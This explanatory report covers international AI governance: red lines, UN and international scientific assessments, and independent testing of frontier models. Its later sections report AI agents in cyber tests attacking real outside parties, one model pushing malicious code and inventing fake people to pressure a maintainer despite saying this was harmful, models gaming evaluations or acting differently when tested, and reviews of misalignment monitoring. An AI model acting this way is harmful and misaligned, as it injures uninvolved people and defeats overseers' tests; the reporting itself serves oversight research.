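In September 2025, before the Dialogue first met, the Global Call for AI Red Lines asked governments to agree on international limits for AI. Red lines appeal to campaigners because they are much simpler than most AI policy. They take away the freedom companies have under voluntary frameworks to decide how much risk is acceptable.

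People use "red line" to mean several things. The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks Athens 2025 Report* (2026), which grew out of expert group discussions, applies the term to uses, behaviours and capabilities. A ban on a use might stop a city from scoring residents on their conduct and cutting benefits for those who score low. A ban on a behaviour might forbid a system from copying itself to other computers without permission. A ban on a capability might keep a company from releasing a model that can guide a novice through making a nerve agent. The ban on a use would bind the city, and a resident could go to court over a breach. The other two would bind the developer, and someone would have to test the model to find out whether it had broken the ban.

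Human rights groups mostly start from uses. Three days before the Dialogue opened, Global Partners Digital, in *Drawing the Line* (2026), called for clear prohibitions on AI systems and uses that pose unacceptable risks to human rights. The group had concluded after the New Delhi summit that AI governance was drifting, and saw red lines as a realistic way forward. The five coalitions then supplied a list of examples:

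- biometric mass surveillance, such as using cameras to identify everyone in a crowd
- social scoring that leads to worse treatment
- manipulative or deceptive design
- systems that enable lethal force
- targeting decisions without meaningful human control
- systems that meaningfully increase chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear threats

The last item could appear in a paper on catastrophic risk, so the list unites campaigners worried about present harms with those worried about future ones, two groups that have often competed for attention. The coalitions argue that these limits already exist in law. International human rights law allows a state to restrict certain rights only if the restriction has a basis in law and is necessary and proportionate, and the coalitions argue that some uses of AI can never pass this test. They also say that a 2024 General Assembly resolution already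 calls for prohibitions or moratoria. This is a clever way to present the demand, because a government that refuses has to explain why its existing obligations do not apply, which is more awkward than rejecting a new treaty.

António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, came close to the idea of red lines when he opened the Dialogue. He appealed for worldwide controls on AI and spoke of "killer robots", according to UNOG Newsroom's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. Xinhua's *UN chief calls for safe, inclusive AI benefiting all* (2026) lists his priorities as safety, human rights, capacity and transparency, and does not mention red lines. Volker Türk, the UN human rights chief, went further in September, calling for red lines, shared safety limits and independent verification. Arete News' *U.N. rights chief pushes AI 'red lines' as nations vie to shape* (2026) reported his call the day before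 the co-chairs released their summary.

### Objections to red lines

Critics can fairly object that many of the proposed lines are vague. It is unclear, for example, whether a ban on "manipulative design", which most people would support, would cover a shopping app that counts down the minutes to the end of a sale. It is just as hard to say when a model "meaningfully" increases a biological threat, since a good chemistry tutor gives a little help to everyone, including would-be attackers. Companies will argue their way round a line that is too loose, while one that is too tight will catch useful products.

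Supporters have two replies. The coalitions rely on human rights law, under which courts have long decided whether measures are necessary and proportionate. The Future Society proposes to collect incident reports, which would show where harm occurs and let officials redraw the lines as the technology changes. Both replies work well for surveillance and social scoring, where there are victims, records and earlier cases, but much less well for a model that might help to cause an epidemic. Courts have no case law on that, and the red lines are meant to prevent such an incident before there is one to report.

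The Dialogue cannot inspect a laboratory or fine a company, and a red line that anyone can cross without consequences may be worse than none if it reassures the public. Türk has called for independent verification, and there seems to be some support for what that would require. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* reports that participants in that summer's AI meetings generally agreed that independent evaluation had to extend beyond the government safety institutes, although they saw practical obstacles to collecting the data. An international red line can also be useful without its own enforcement mechanism, because a parliament can copy it into national law, with penalties, and campaigners can use it to embarrass a minister who refuses to act. This is probably the more realistic route, but it leaves out the countries whose governments want the surveillance.

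The United States and China are the hardest problem, because most of the companies that build the strongest models are based there. Neither country's position leaves much room for limits written by others. The G20 Interfaith Forum's *The First UN Global AI Dialogue Day 2, Part 2* reports that the American representative in Geneva, Katy Strickland, talked about adopting AI widely and relying on industry "as a full partner". Brookings reports that China wants to build an alternative set of institutions for governing AI.

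Supporters can point out that the 1997 treaty against anti-personnel landmines went ahead without the United States, Russia or China. That precedent is encouraging for items on the coalitions' list such as facial recognition, which almost any police force can buy, just as almost any army could lay mines. A ban by a hundred willing countries would therefore protect many people. But a ban on dangerous capabilities would change very little if none of the countries adopting it had a frontier developer.

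However, the great powers have their own reasons to keep weapons knowledge away from terrorists, and might accept a limit on AI that spreads it. They have far less reason to accept limits on their own armies and police. A campaign could lose the achievable items by insisting on the whole list at once, but if it dropped the difficult ones, it would lose many of the rights groups that now support it.

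### Whether universality is worth the price

Joris de Mooij argues in *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (Center on International Cooperation, 2026) that the Dialogue's inclusiveness gives it legitimacy but also makes it harder for countries to agree on anything of substance. The national statements give his argument some support. According to EJIL: Talk!, the statements by Japan and Türkiye and the joint statement by the Group of 77 and China, a bloc of more than 130 developing countries, do not mention human rights, dignity or freedom.

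The summits suggest that the number of countries matters less than this argument implies. The few leaders in Seoul agreed on nothing more binding than the far larger group in New Delhi did, and the United States joined that larger group a year after refusing to sign in Paris. Whether a country agrees seems to depend more on what the text requires of it than on how many others take part. However, when nearly every country takes part, an agreement is likely to focus on development and access to technology, because most countries need them, and to give less attention to limits on surveillance.

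The UN dialogue's legitimacy is valuable because, as Global Partners Digital notes, the existing frameworks from bodies such as the G7, the OECD and the Council of Europe cover only small groups of states, while people in the countries left out are among the most exposed to harm. But so far the meeting has more legitimacy than its results. The summary records the judgement of two ambassadors, who acknowledged that views still differ on the "scope, priorities and institutional forms" of AI governance. A rights group in Nairobi cannot cite the summary as a commitment by its government, because the government did not agree to it.

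The second Dialogue, in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027, will be a better test of the trade-off. Its co-chairs, Mutryce Agatha Williams of Saint Kitts and Nevis and Jihoon Cha of South Korea, must hold consultations at which governments agree on "common understandings" about the priorities for international AI governance. These understandings will feed into a high-level review of the UN's wider digital agreement in September 2027, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026). This time delegations will be able to object to wording they dislike. Because the consultations are intergovernmental, outside groups may have less access at the point when the text matters more.

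In October the project that the Global Network Initiative runs with its Delhi partner published an open letter, MAP-AI (2026), calling for human rights to be at the centre of AI governance. Eighty organisations and individuals endorsed it. At the next stage, the support of one ambassador may help more than another eighty signatures. Global Partners Digital advises groups to work through their countries' missions to the United Nations, and groups that want red lines among the common understandings will need a government to propose them. If a government succeeds, campaigners will have seven weeks to take the wording to the summit in Geneva.

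## Scientific assessments written for governments

A government that proposes a red line has to explain why the danger is real, and most countries lack experts who can assess the strongest models. Some academics try to fill this gap by summarizing AI research for officials. Two international efforts now do this regularly. The International AI Safety Report, chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, grew out of the Bletchley summit. The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which the General Assembly created together with the Dialogue, published its first report in July 2026. Neither recommends policies, so their influence depends on whether governments trust the evidence and act on it.

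### How the Safety Report is written

More than thirty people, mostly from universities and research institutes, wrote the latest edition, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), which came out in February 2026. The UK AI Security Institute provides the report's secretariat jointly with Mila, the Quebec institute that Bengio founded.

Outside specialists read the early drafts. The writers then send a full draft to a group of senior researchers, an advisory panel, and reviewers from companies and civil society. Governments and international organisations nominate the advisory panel. The published list includes the EU, the OECD, the UN and 29 countries, among them China but not the United States. About thirty organisations are listed as civil society reviewers of the 2026 edition, including the Ada Lovelace Institute, the African Centre for Technology Studies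 and NASSCOM, the trade association of India's software industry. Eighteen companies also reviewed the draft, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

None of these reviewers can insist on a change. The advisory panel gives only technical feedback, and the writers adopt comments where they think it appropriate. Neither a foreign ministry nor a charity with a good study has formal power over the wording, so both have to persuade the writers.

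The report often presents an open question as a range of possibilities. For example, it says AI progress up to 2030 could plausibly slow, continue at its recent pace or speed up dramatically. A disclaimer says the text does not necessarily represent the views of any individual writer or adviser, so readers can't tell who would defend a particular sentence.

Bengio's several roles have attracted criticism. Kahl (2026), in *One Expert, Many Seats*, points out that in April 2025 the British government announced a £720,000 contract for Mila without competition, and that the first reason it gave was Bengio's position as chair. Bengio also sits on the advisory board of a funding programme that pays for a project he leads. Kahl accepts that each role may be properly governed, but objects that nobody has shown that anyone checks how the roles fit together. Publishing an account of who makes that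 check would be an easy way to address his objection.

### How the UN panel works

The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) sets out a more formal process for choosing the UN panel's experts. The Secretary-General publishes an open call and recommends forty people, and the Assembly appoints them for three years. No more than two may share a nationality or an employer, and UN staff cannot serve.

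Three UN bodies reviewed more than 2,600 candidates for the Independent International Scientific Panel, Inquirer reported. The United States then demanded a vote on the list of chosen experts and called the panel an overreach of the UN's mandate. The General Assembly approved the list by 117 votes to 2, with only the United States and Paraguay against, according to Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel*. Ukraine abstained and raised a possible conflict of interest involving an expert nominated by Russia. Two of the panel's forty members are American, despite the US objection.

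The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI first met in March 2026 and had about three months to write its preliminary report (2026). According to the report, the panel held a three-day meeting in person and more than sixty meetings online. Staff of the United Nations University helped to draft and edit the report, and answered to the panel on content. The panel planned to consult outside experts more widely only after publication, whereas the Safety Report gets most of its outside comments beforehand.

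The panel's text does not need government approval. In *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, Oweke, who negotiated for a bloc of 134 developing countries, recalls that the bloc wanted governments to give the panel administrative guidance and have more say in nominations. He recalls that richer countries fiercely opposed any channel for government influence. The richer countries largely prevailed. The co-chairs hear governments' views at up to two meetings a year with the Assembly but need not adopt them.

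The panel describes its report as a "broad consensus" and does not expect any member to endorse every point. In February 2026, diplomats and experts at a meeting summarised in the United Nations Foundation's *Multilateral AI Diplomacy* (2026) had recommended that scientific panels make disagreements explicit and explain the assumptions behind them. The panel lists seven areas where it could not yet draw confident conclusions, including the effect of AI on jobs, but does not show whether its forty members were all unsure about these areas or were evenly divided. Tech Policy Press' *The UN Scientific Panel on AI’s Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its* objects that the panel should have explained how it settles the report's content when members disagree.

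### Conflicts of interest on the UN panel

Candidates for the UN panel must disclose their financial, professional and personal interests, and members must keep the disclosures up to date, but the Assembly's resolution does not require anyone to publish them. Oweke counts four members who work mainly for large American technology companies, some of which face accusations of suppressing unfavourable research by their employees.

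The panel names its donors as the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, but Tech Policy Press objects that it does not disclose how much they gave and that naming donors does not manage their influence. In *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties*, Ahmed (2026) reported close links between the panel and donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic. These links are awkward because the panel published an assessment of an incident at OpenAI the same week, but they do not show that a donor changed a finding.

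Excluding everyone with industry ties would deprive the panel of people who know how companies build their models. The United Nations University (2025) recommended that scientific bodies draw on private-sector knowledge in ways that avoid conflicts of interest. The panel could do this by publishing each member's interests and having members step aside from passages that affect their employers.

### What the two reports found

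The Safety Report found that models had become more likely to tell a test from real use and to exploit loopholes in evaluations, so dangerous abilities could go unnoticed before release. It also found that most efforts to manage the risks were still voluntary, although a few jurisdictions had begun to make some practices legal requirements.

The UN panel reached a similar conclusion about control. It found no scientific guarantee that AI agents (systems that plan and act towards a goal with little supervision) will follow their instructions, and it found growing evidence that some already violate them. The panel covered who benefits from AI in more depth than the Safety Report did. By the estimates it cites, the United States has 75 per cent of the computing power in the world's top 500 AI supercomputers and China has 15 per cent, and most countries depend on systems they cannot inspect.

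The panel also warned that AI performs badly in most languages. In Tigrinya, which millions of people speak in Eritrea and Ethiopia, machine translation turned "intravenous antibiotics" into "intravenous insecticides". The example comes from Nigatu and colleagues' *Viability of machine translation for healthcare in low-resourced languages* (2025). Like Nigatu and colleagues, academics usually reach governments through such a body by producing a clear result that its members find and trust, without needing a seat on it.

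Definitions can spread in the same way, because people who draft laws often borrow them. The panel describes AI systems as machine systems that "perceive, learn and act". In *How the UN’s Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, Salvaggio (2026) compares this with earlier wording from the OECD and the EU's AI Act and argues that successive definitions have made the people who build the systems less visible. He approves of the report's statement that harm comes mainly from decisions about design and deployment, but thinks the definition undermines it. The wording could matter in a law on liability, where a court has to decide which person or company was at fault.

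### How much evidence a rule needs

Both bodies describe an "evidence dilemma". Bengio and colleagues explain that a government that acts too early may entrench ineffective measures, while one that waits for conclusive data may leave people exposed to serious harm. Researchers and policymakers disagree about which mistake is worse.

The finding on tests supports those who want policy tied closely to evidence. Suppose a parliament had passed a law in 2023 allowing companies to release any model that passed a fixed set of safety tests. If newer models can recognise those tests, passing them is much weaker evidence of safety than the legislators intended. But companies would have built their procedures around the tests and might well defend them.

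People on the other side worry that calls for proof can go on forever. Tobacco companies spent decades asking for more research on smoking and cancer while selling cigarettes. AI companies are well placed to do something similar, because they hold the records of how their models behave and, as Oweke notes, industry funds much of the research. Regulators may never get the data if they have to prove harm before they can demand it.

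Anyone who demands evidence that a new law will work should demand the same of existing arrangements, including the company frameworks the law would replace. The UN panel counted more than forty types of instrument for governing AI and found that their real-world effects are rarely measured.

Both sides should find it easier to accept rules that produce evidence. A law could require developers to report serious incidents, measure energy use by a common standard or give outside testers access to their models. Qinghua Lu, a member of the UN panel, points out that aviation and medicine learned to manage danger partly through incident reports and independent scrutiny. One such rule would be the duty to report chatbot errors in the patients' charity example, which would be useful even if it only showed the ministry that errors were rare. The main objections are the cost to small developers and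 the risk that officials collect reports nobody reads.

Such rules are less useful against dangers whose first clear evidence might be a disaster. According to the panel, studies show that AI is lowering the expertise needed to develop biological agents, but the extent of the risk remains poorly understood. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several companies added safeguards to new models because tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices make biological weapons. Much of the disagreement is about whether the law should require every developer to add safeguards when tests cannot rule out this kind of danger.

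### Comparison with the climate panel

Both critics and supporters have called the UN panel an "IPCC for AI", according to Chatham House's *Can the UN’s new AI governance efforts weather the AI race?* (2025). Oweke puts the assessment cycle of the IPCC (Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change) at six to seven years, while the AI panel has to report every year.

Governments also have far more control over the IPCC than over the AI panel. They help define the IPCC's questions, review its drafts and approve its summary for policymakers line by line. A reluctant government therefore has many chances to weaken a sentence, and Oweke says that approval has become harder as climate change has become more political. But a government that has accepted every line cannot easily dismiss the summary in later negotiations. The AI panel's findings do not commit any government to anything, and the United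 States has already rejected the panel itself.

The IPCC's first assessment, published in 1990, gave negotiators a shared scientific basis for the 1992 climate convention, and later assessments informed later agreements. Global emissions kept rising, however, so even this well-established panel has influenced agreements more visibly than behavior. Its record gives little reason to think that better summaries of AI research would be enough to change what companies do.

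The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) proposed a compromise in which an advisory council would review the AI panel's annual report and could add footnotes, so that objectors could record their doubts without removing a finding. The Assembly's resolution does not create such a council. It also leaves the panel to write most of its own rules of procedure, whereas in the IPCC all the member governments set the rules.

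### Whether the reports arrive too late

Even a yearly report can go out of date quickly. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues wrote that AI agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour. The UN panel cites research in which the length of such tasks doubled every four to seven months. At that pace, the task length would rise from half an hour to between one hour forty minutes and four hours within a year.

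The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI publishes short thematic briefs between its annual reports. In the summer of 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The panel released a brief on the incident on 21 September, as world leaders gathered in New York. In the panel's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), Bengio said that three conditions had occurred together in a real system: a misaligned goal, the ability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it. The panel did not predict a severe loss of control, but it concluded that stopping this incident did not prove that people could control more capable agents.

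The brief reached governments while they were still discussing the incident, which an annual report could not have done. But the panel released it as an "advance unedited version", and Oweke notes that briefs undergo less scientific scrutiny than the annual reports. Accepting less scrutiny for the sake of speed is reasonable when assessing one event, provided that the panel corrects any mistakes as publicly as it announced its findings. There is less reason to do so for a slower-moving subject, such as the skills countries need to benefit from AI. The panel had released a brief on that subject by 20 November, according to the UN Innovation Network's *Thematic Brief on AI Capacity-Building*.

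### Whether two bodies are needed

The Safety Report and the UN panel share some of the same people. Bengio chairs the Safety Report and co-chairs the panel with the journalist Maria Ressa. Two other panel members, Teresa Ludermir and Bernhard Schölkopf, are senior advisers to the Safety Report. The panel also cites the Safety Report repeatedly, including for the evidence dilemma. Agreement between the two is therefore weaker confirmation than agreement between separate teams.

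Bengio replies that the Safety Report and the UN panel divide the work. The 2026 Safety Report dropped bias, privacy, copyright and environmental effects to concentrate on risks from the most advanced models. The UN panel covers a wider range of subjects, including health, education, child safety and culture. The division is far from complete, since the panel devoted its Hugging Face brief to loss of control, one of the Safety Report's main subjects.

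A better reason to keep both the Safety Report and the UN panel is that they get their authority in different ways. A country with no expert advising the Safety Report could still vote on the UN panel's membership, so it has more reason to regard the panel's findings as partly its own. The Safety Report does not depend on a General Assembly vote and could continue if the UN process stalled.

The General Assembly's resolution limits the UN panel to non-military AI, so campaigners who want red lines on lethal force or military targeting will have to find evidence elsewhere.

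### Traces of use

Both bodies have a guaranteed audience. The British AI minister promised to showcase the 2026 Safety Report at the New Delhi summit, and India's electronics minister wrote a foreword to it. Yet Mark Brakel found subjects missing from the summit's official outcome, including loss of control, which has its own chapter in the report.

The Geneva Dialogue also shows little influence from the UN panel's report. One of the co-chairs' four areas of convergence, on gaps between countries, closely resembles the panel's findings, but governments were already pressing that issue. The panel's central warning, that safeguards cannot keep pace with AI's capabilities, is not among the four areas.

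It would be even harder to show that either report changed a national law, because legislators can use a finding without citing it, or cite a report to support a bill they have already written.

Shortly before the Dialogue, Ressa asked of the United Nations, "will its Member States move?" (Global Issues, *Global push for AI governance amid warnings of ‘catastrophic harm’*, 2026). The panel's next annual report is due in time for the second Dialogue in May 2027, according to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report* page. The UN General Assembly told that meeting's co-chairs to take account of earlier summaries and stakeholders' contributions when they seek common understandings, but that instruction did not mention the panel's reports. Governments may also decide whether the panel's mandate continues when they review the UN's digital agreement in September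 2027.

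## Independent testing of AI models

AI companies make many of the measurements that scientists rely on in their summaries, and independent testers check them. A scorecard can show whether a company published the safety framework it promised, but testers have to examine the model to learn whether it behaves as the company describes. Their findings depend heavily on what the company lets them see.

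### What each level of access reveals

The patients' charity with forty reports of dangerous doses needs only the public chatbot to show that the fault exists. This kind of testing costs little and covers the product customers use. But the tester sees only the combined output of the model, the filters around it and the company's hidden instructions. If the chatbot refuses a question, the tester can't tell whether the refusal came from the model or a filter. The company can also close the account of anyone who breaks its terms of use, even for research.

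Some testers get a special interface, which may offer unreleased models, the raw reasoning a model writes out before it answers, or a version without filters. The UK AI Security Institute's (UK AISI) *Incident Report* says the institute can turn off developers' filters against cyberattacks because it is a trusted testing partner. With such an interface, the charity could ask thousands of dosage questions overnight and compare the answers with and without the filters. The unfiltered answers would show what might happen if the filters failed, but patients don't use the unfiltered version. Companies usually ask these testers to keep some of what they learn confidential.

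Internal documents and logs show how a company behaves, which can matter as much as how its model behaves. From May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's filters against biological weapons did not run on the platforms where contractors rated its models' answers. About 50,000 people had access and generated some 133 million exchanges, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Testers could not have discovered this by questioning the public chatbot, and it became known because Anthropic disclosed it. Testers who read internal documents normally have to let the company review their report before publication. The review may be limited to trade secrets and security details, or it may allow the company to block the whole report.

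The deepest access is to a model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour. Testers with the weights can study the model's inner workings or retrain it to see what changes, though few universities have enough computing power to do this with the largest models. Some developers, many of them Chinese, publish their weights. After that, nobody can cut off a critic's access to the model, and other researchers can repeat a test years later. Leading American companies keep the weights of their strongest models secret, partly because they fear theft.

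### Who does the testing

Government AI safety institutes have public money and can handle secret information about weapons or cyberattacks. They also answer to ministers, who can change what the institutes study.

The best-known non-profit evaluator is METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), an American organisation that studies what AI agents can do and whether they might escape human control. In early 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI joined its pilot study of the risks from AI agents used inside the companies. Each gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw reasoning, according to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. METR can publish criticism that a government might find awkward, but it has no legal power and needs each company's consent to test its internal models.

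University researchers mostly use public products and published weights. They can pick subjects that neither a ministry nor METR would choose, such as medical translation in a language that few computer scientists speak. A few work more closely with the companies. UK AISI's *Updates on AISI's work* lists a study of corrupted training data by the institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national centre for data science. It also lists grants of up to £200,000 that academics and civil society could apply for. For most academics, though, the immediate problem is that the company may object to the test.

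### The institutes since Bletchley

The British institute is now a directorate of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (Jones, 2026, *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute*). In February 2025 the government renamed it from the AI Safety Institute to the AI Security Institute and said the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. This took it further from the present harms that Hawes and Hall wanted the summits to address. Its output still extends beyond security. In 2026 it published work on flattery by chatbots and on whether AI systems admit to being machines when asked.

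The American institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025, with more emphasis on industry standards and national security. It has continued to work with its British counterpart. The two agreed in April 2024 to test models together and share access, and that year they examined new models from Anthropic and OpenAI before release. In 2026 they jointly tested Kimi K3, a Chinese model, and found that its cyber abilities trailed those of the leading American models.

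The institutes' international network, which grew out of the Seoul summit, has dropped "safety" from its name and is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. In 2025 its members jointly tested AI agents for fraud, leaks of sensitive information and cybersecurity threats, and in 2026 they met in Seoul to work on common methods. Common methods are useful because a company would find it harder to dismiss a result that several countries had obtained in the same way. But the network cannot make a company submit a model, and UK AISI describes its own work with Anthropic and OpenAI as voluntary.

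### METR's reviews of Anthropic

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) assesses the risk from misalignment, which occurs when a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. It argues that the company's models are unlikely to be hiding strong abilities, that the misalignment Anthropic knows about would do little harm, and that severe misalignment running through all of a model's behaviour is very unlikely to have escaped notice. It adds that if the company is wrong, its safeguards will probably limit the damage. Anthropic concluded that the risk of catastrophe was low, having called it very low in February.

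Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They worked only from the internal version of the risk report and described their review as "relatively lightweight". Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that its methods would detect the risk if it were higher.

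Anthropic could cite this as agreement, but a low risk that depends on limited capabilities will not stay low if the models keep improving. The review also shows that unpublished documents can add to public evidence, since examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version led METR to think the company's monitoring was weaker than outsiders could have known. But Jurkovic and colleagues ran no experiments of their own for the review, so they had little chance of finding anything Anthropic had overlooked.

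Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it. It redacted nothing, and the reviewers changed some wording but none of their conclusions. By then the company had announced better terms for future work. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), it promised METR access similar to an employee's. Six METR staff moved into the company's offices with company equipment, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reported that the company can still require some redactions but cannot veto their findings.

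METR published its first results under high access on 5 November, on how far AI is speeding up AI development. This matters because very fast progress could outrun the safeguards. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

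Readers cannot check much of the reasoning in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative. The company said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. Anthropic had redacted nothing under the earlier terms, which were less favourable to METR and gave the company a veto. Evaluators who see more have more to leave out, which helps explain the difference. Deeper access can therefore produce better-informed conclusions that the public has to take on trust.

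METR at least had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and to say whether they mattered to its findings. It used this right to publish a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

Earlier in 2026, METR influenced the text of an Anthropic risk report. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that the February edition did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk from automated research was very low. In May, METR (2026) published an updated review and said it expected Anthropic to revise the public report along the lines the update described. This influence on the report's wording is unusually well documented, but it is not evidence that Anthropic trained or used its models differently.

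### The British test of Mythos 5

In late July 2026, UK AISI was comparing two simulated computer networks that it uses to measure AI models' hacking skills. It did 122 runs with seven models, including 43 with Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5. In each run, the model had to retrieve a protected piece of data from the network. The institute gave the models internet access and switched off the developers' cyber filters to measure the most the models could do.

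On 28 July the institute's security team noticed unusual data leaving a test system and stopped the runs within about an hour. In ten of the runs, agents had acted against real people or organisations outside the exercise. The institute counted nineteen such actions, seventeen by Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a public software project and invented people to pressure the maintainer into accepting the code. The maintainer refused, and the institute found no evidence of real-world harm.

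UK AISI published this a week later and accepted part of the blame. Some instructions had misled the agents into treating the task as impossible within the rules. Nobody had told them to leave real people alone, and no system was monitoring the runs live. The institute also admitted that in several cases the agents failed only because people were vigilant.

In the follow-up study, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) examined why the model had behaved this way. During the test it had often described the maintainer as a simulated character, so it may have made an honest mistake. The researchers rebuilt the situation with a fake internet and returned the model to the moment before it submitted the code. They edited its summary of its earlier work to include up to sixteen pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was real or had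 nothing to do with the exercise. They let the model continue, and separately asked it whether an attack would harm anyone.

With about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would harm a real person and was outside the exercise. Yet it attacked in every sample the researchers observed, even with all sixteen additions. When they also explicitly told it not to attack, it still did in three of twenty-five samples. Six of the seven models in this experiment often attacked in situations where, when asked, they said an attack would cause harm. The result depends partly on the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, three models showed a clear gap between what they said and what they did.

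This result is awkward for anyone who tests a model by interviewing it. A regulator that gave Mythos 5 a questionnaire on the ethics of hacking might have been satisfied with the answers.

Järviniemi and colleagues could read the models' full reasoning. They also agreed with Anthropic that a few researchers on each side would see complete transcripts, while a larger group would see redacted ones. The institute also arranged for METR to review the case independently, which was sensible because the institute was investigating an accident in its own laboratory and the maintainer had never agreed to take part in an experiment.

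Anthropic first responded that the incident showed the need for a broader conversation about how to test such agents safely, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026). Anthropic was later franker about the model. In *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), published on the same day as the institute's study, it confirmed that Mythos 5 had taken unsanctioned actions in nine of its 43 runs. The company called this conduct "a severe form of dishonesty", as Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Identities* (2026) reported.

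XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and the institute both found that newer Claude models attacked far less. Anthropic suggested that better training may have helped, but the institute could not rule out that the models attacked less because they had noticed they were being tested. Anthropic has an obvious interest in the first explanation, and deciding between the two would probably require knowing how it trained the models. The institute's researchers say they would need detailed information about training even to explain why Mythos 5's actions differed from its words.

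The clearest change in conduct so far is that the institute no longer gives agents open internet access as standard in its cyber tests. Other testers had reason to take note, because the Hugging Face break-in, over which California is suing OpenAI, happened in the same month. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three more cases, in which Claude models entered real computer systems because an outside evaluator's test environment had a faulty connection to the internet.

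### Protection for uninvited researchers

METR and the British institute test models by agreement with developers. A doctoral student studying whether a chatbot gives worse medical advice to poor people may have no such agreement. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) proposed protecting researchers from both lawsuits and account suspensions. Protection from suspension may matter more from day to day, since a company can close an account immediately, while a lawsuit is expensive for both sides.

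Companies reasonably worry that criminals would pose as researchers. Longpre and his co-authors suggested that universities or other trusted bodies could vet applicants, which would also stop a company from admitting only testers it likes. But a company can waive only its own legal claims. Prosecutors could still bring charges, and third parties whose data turns up in a test could still sue. Protecting researchers from those risks would require a change in the law.

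*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) sets out how researchers could report the flaws they find in AI models. It borrows from computer security, where people have reported software faults in standard ways for decades. The paper proposes a common form for describing a flaw, company programmes that accept reports on a wide range of problems, and a centre that passes each report to everyone it affects. The centre is the most original part. A weakness in one company's model often exists in its competitors' models too, and a student who has told one company may not know whom to tell at the others.

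Companies have adopted the parts that resemble their existing security work. OpenAI and Anthropic both invite reports of ordinary security flaws and have paid outsiders to find ways round their models' safeguards, sometimes by invitation only. The companies choose which problems to reward, so the student with evidence of biased medical advice gets much less from these programmes than a skilled hacker does. In 2025, UK AISI and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre examined how far software security methods can be adapted to AI safeguards. A shared centre would go much further than the companies' current programmes if the companies committed to act on its reports.

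### Whether access should be compulsory

Sceptics point out that a company can end any of these arrangements. In September 2026, a month after the British institute published its incident report, Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without giving it to the institute first. Jones reported that this had not happened before. US government restrictions, rather than the report, may explain the decision. The Trump administration had imposed an export ban on the previous generation that summer, and Anthropic said that Mythos 5.1 was available only to American organisations and that it was working with the US government to widen access. The institute had results for the model by 23 October, but it had lost the chance to find faults before release, which is a large part of its purpose.

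Anthropic says that independent evaluators should hold no shares in the company and not depend on it financially or operationally. Yet an evaluator working in the company's offices on its equipment cannot finish the job if the company ends the arrangement. When METR agreed to investigate Anthropic's other incidents, the initial term was eight weeks and could be extended only if both sides agreed, according to Anthropic. An evaluator in that position might tone down its report to get another contract, perhaps without noticing.

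METR's October review and the British incident report show that testers with voluntary access can publish things a company dislikes. These two cases are not enough to dismiss the objection, because outsiders cannot see which criticisms testers dropped or which companies never gave them access.

Supporters of compulsory access can cite the EU's Digital Services Act, which covers online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly EU users. A researcher who wants a platform's internal data applies to a national regulator. The researcher must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding, protect the data and publish the results free of charge. If the regulator approves, the platform must provide the data needed to study systemic risks, such as effects on elections or children. The platform can object on grounds of security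 or trade secrets, but it must then propose another way to give access.

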